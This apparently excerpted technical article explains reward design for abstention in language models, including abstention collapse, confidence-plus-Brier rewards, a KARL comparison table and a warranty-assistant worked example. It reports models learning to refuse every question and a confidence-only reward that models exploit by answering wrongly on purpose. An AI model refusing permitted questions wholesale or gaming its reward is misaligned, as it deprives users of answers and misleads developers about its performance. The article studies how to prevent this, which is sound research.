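A reward for abstaining can also lead a model to abstain on everything. In *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), this happened to models trained with TruthRL's three-valued reward on general-knowledge questions without documents. Early in training, most groups of replies that influenced abstention contained only wrong answers and abstentions, and in such groups abstaining always gets a positive advantage. In the worst run, the model soon abstained on every question. All its replies to a question then earned the same reward, so it had nothing to learn from.

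The KL penalty might seem to prevent this, since it discourages drift from a starting model that answers most questions. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* *and the KL Anchor*, explain why it can fail. Write the probability of answering as $s=\sigma(v)$, where $v$ is a number that training adjusts and $v_0$ is its starting value. If abstaining earns 0, answering is worth $m=p-c(1-p)$, and the training objective changes with $v$ at the rate

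$$s(1-s)\,\big[m-\beta(v-v_0)\big].$$

The first term in the brackets is the effect of the reward, and the second is the effect of the KL penalty. Both are multiplied by $s(1-s)$, which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but only about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. Training therefore does almost nothing to make the model answer more often when it rarely answers, which is when that change is most needed.

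If each question had its own $v$, the model would learn to abstain only where a mistake was likely. But questions share the model's weights, so losses on hard questions also make the model less willing to answer easy ones. According to Che and colleagues, this collapse happens only if answering every question in the training set loses points on average.

That condition may explain why the same reward worked for Wei and colleagues. With retrieved documents, their Llama model was initially right on about 53% of the test questions it answered, just above the 50% threshold. Without documents, the same model was right on about 41% in Gao and colleagues' experiment. But the condition doesn't guarantee a lasting collapse. Mohamadi and colleagues found that a penalty of 20 led to permanent abstention on logic puzzles. With a penalty of 10, the model briefly abstained on 97% of easy puzzles, then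 recovered.

Che and colleagues reproduced the collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B. They tracked 500 questions that the model answered correctly about 95% of the time when forced to answer. Within ten training steps, its median probability of choosing to answer them fell from 100% to below 1%. When the researchers removed the reward signal from only the hard questions, the model kept answering the easy ones. A larger model also collapsed but recovered after more than 6,000 steps. A developer could easily miss such a collapse, because the average reward rises towards zero as the model stops making mistakes.

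### Train the confidence, set the threshold later

The repair that Che and colleagues propose is to remove abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence $r$ between 0 and 1. With $Y=1$ for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$2Y+1-(Y-r)^2.$$

The last part, the Brier score, is highest on average when the reported confidence equals the true chance of being right. The developer applies the threshold only after training, so the model can never learn a habit of abstaining.

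The $2Y$ term is necessary because the confidence score alone can reward wrong answers. A model with a 40% chance of being right receives an average of 0.76 for reporting 40%, but could receive 1 by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting 0%. With the extra term, the first option averages 1.56 and the second still receives 1. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), accuracy fell from 9.3% to zero when the reward was the Brier score alone.

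With the combined reward, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions it answered after the threshold was applied rose from 47% to about 80%. The researchers read the confidence from the model's internal state with a small added component, so they haven't shown that the model can state it reliably in words. They also used short questions without documents. For grounding, $Y$ would have to record whether the sources support the answer instead of whether the answer is true.

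Gao and colleagues keep abstention in training but reward it only when none of the sampled answers to a question is correct. They also begin by training on half the questions with a reward for correct answers alone. Whether this beats the three-valued reward depends on the model and the cost of mistakes:

| Model and training | Correct | Wrong | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, three-valued reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 23.4 |
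| Llama-3.1-8B, KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 26.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, three-valued reward | 11.9% | 5.1% | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, KARL | 26.3% | 24.2% | 2.1 |

KARL preserved more correct answers in both models, but Qwen's extra mistakes outweighed the extra correct answers when one point was deducted for each mistake. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead adjusts the advantage of abstaining according to how many attempts in the group were right. This method beat the fixed reward on only 17 of 31 test sets.

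### What to tell the customer

Suppose the assistant knows that about 10% of phone warranties cover water damage, but the customer's warranty doesn't mention water damage. Suppose also that a partial answer stating what the warranty does contain is worth half a point. The table compares four replies. In the last column, the warranty is the only evidence and a mistake loses 1 point.

| Reply | Right-or-wrong scoring | Mistake costs 1 | Mistake costs 9 | Only the warranty counts |
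|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, it covers water damage." | 0.1 | −0.8 | −8.0 | −1 |
| "No, it doesn't cover water damage." | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | −1 |
| "I don't know." | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Partial answer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A penalty for factual mistakes discourages the confident yes, but with a penalty of 1, a flat no still scores best. That answer is probably true, but the assistant would be guessing from other companies' warranties. If the customer believed it and her phone was covered, she might never make a valid claim. When only the warranty counts as evidence, both guesses score lower than the partial answer, whatever the size of the penalty.

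The option of a partial answer also raises the threshold for a full one. If the partial answer is worth $b$, it takes the place of $a$ in the formula, so the assistant should give a full answer only when

$$p>\frac{b+c}{1+c}.$$

At $b=0.5$ and $c=1$, the threshold rises from 50% to 75%. Kalai and colleagues describe a similar goal, which is for the model to give the most useful response that meets the confidence target. For example, if an exact date falls short of the target, "sometime in autumn" might meet it.

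The half point has to depend on what the partial answer contains. If any partial answer earned it, the assistant could get it on every question by repeating the sentence about the battery. A good reply would be: "Your warranty covers the battery for 12 months but doesn't mention water damage, so ask the manufacturer before you pay for a repair." Unlike the bare refusals that people rated poorly, this reply gives the customer a next step. It also doesn't imply that water damage is excluded just because the warranty doesn't mention it.

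The assistant can say that a warranty doesn't mention water damage only if it has the whole warranty. If a search returned only the page on batteries, the assistant should say that this page doesn't mention water damage and offer to check the rest.
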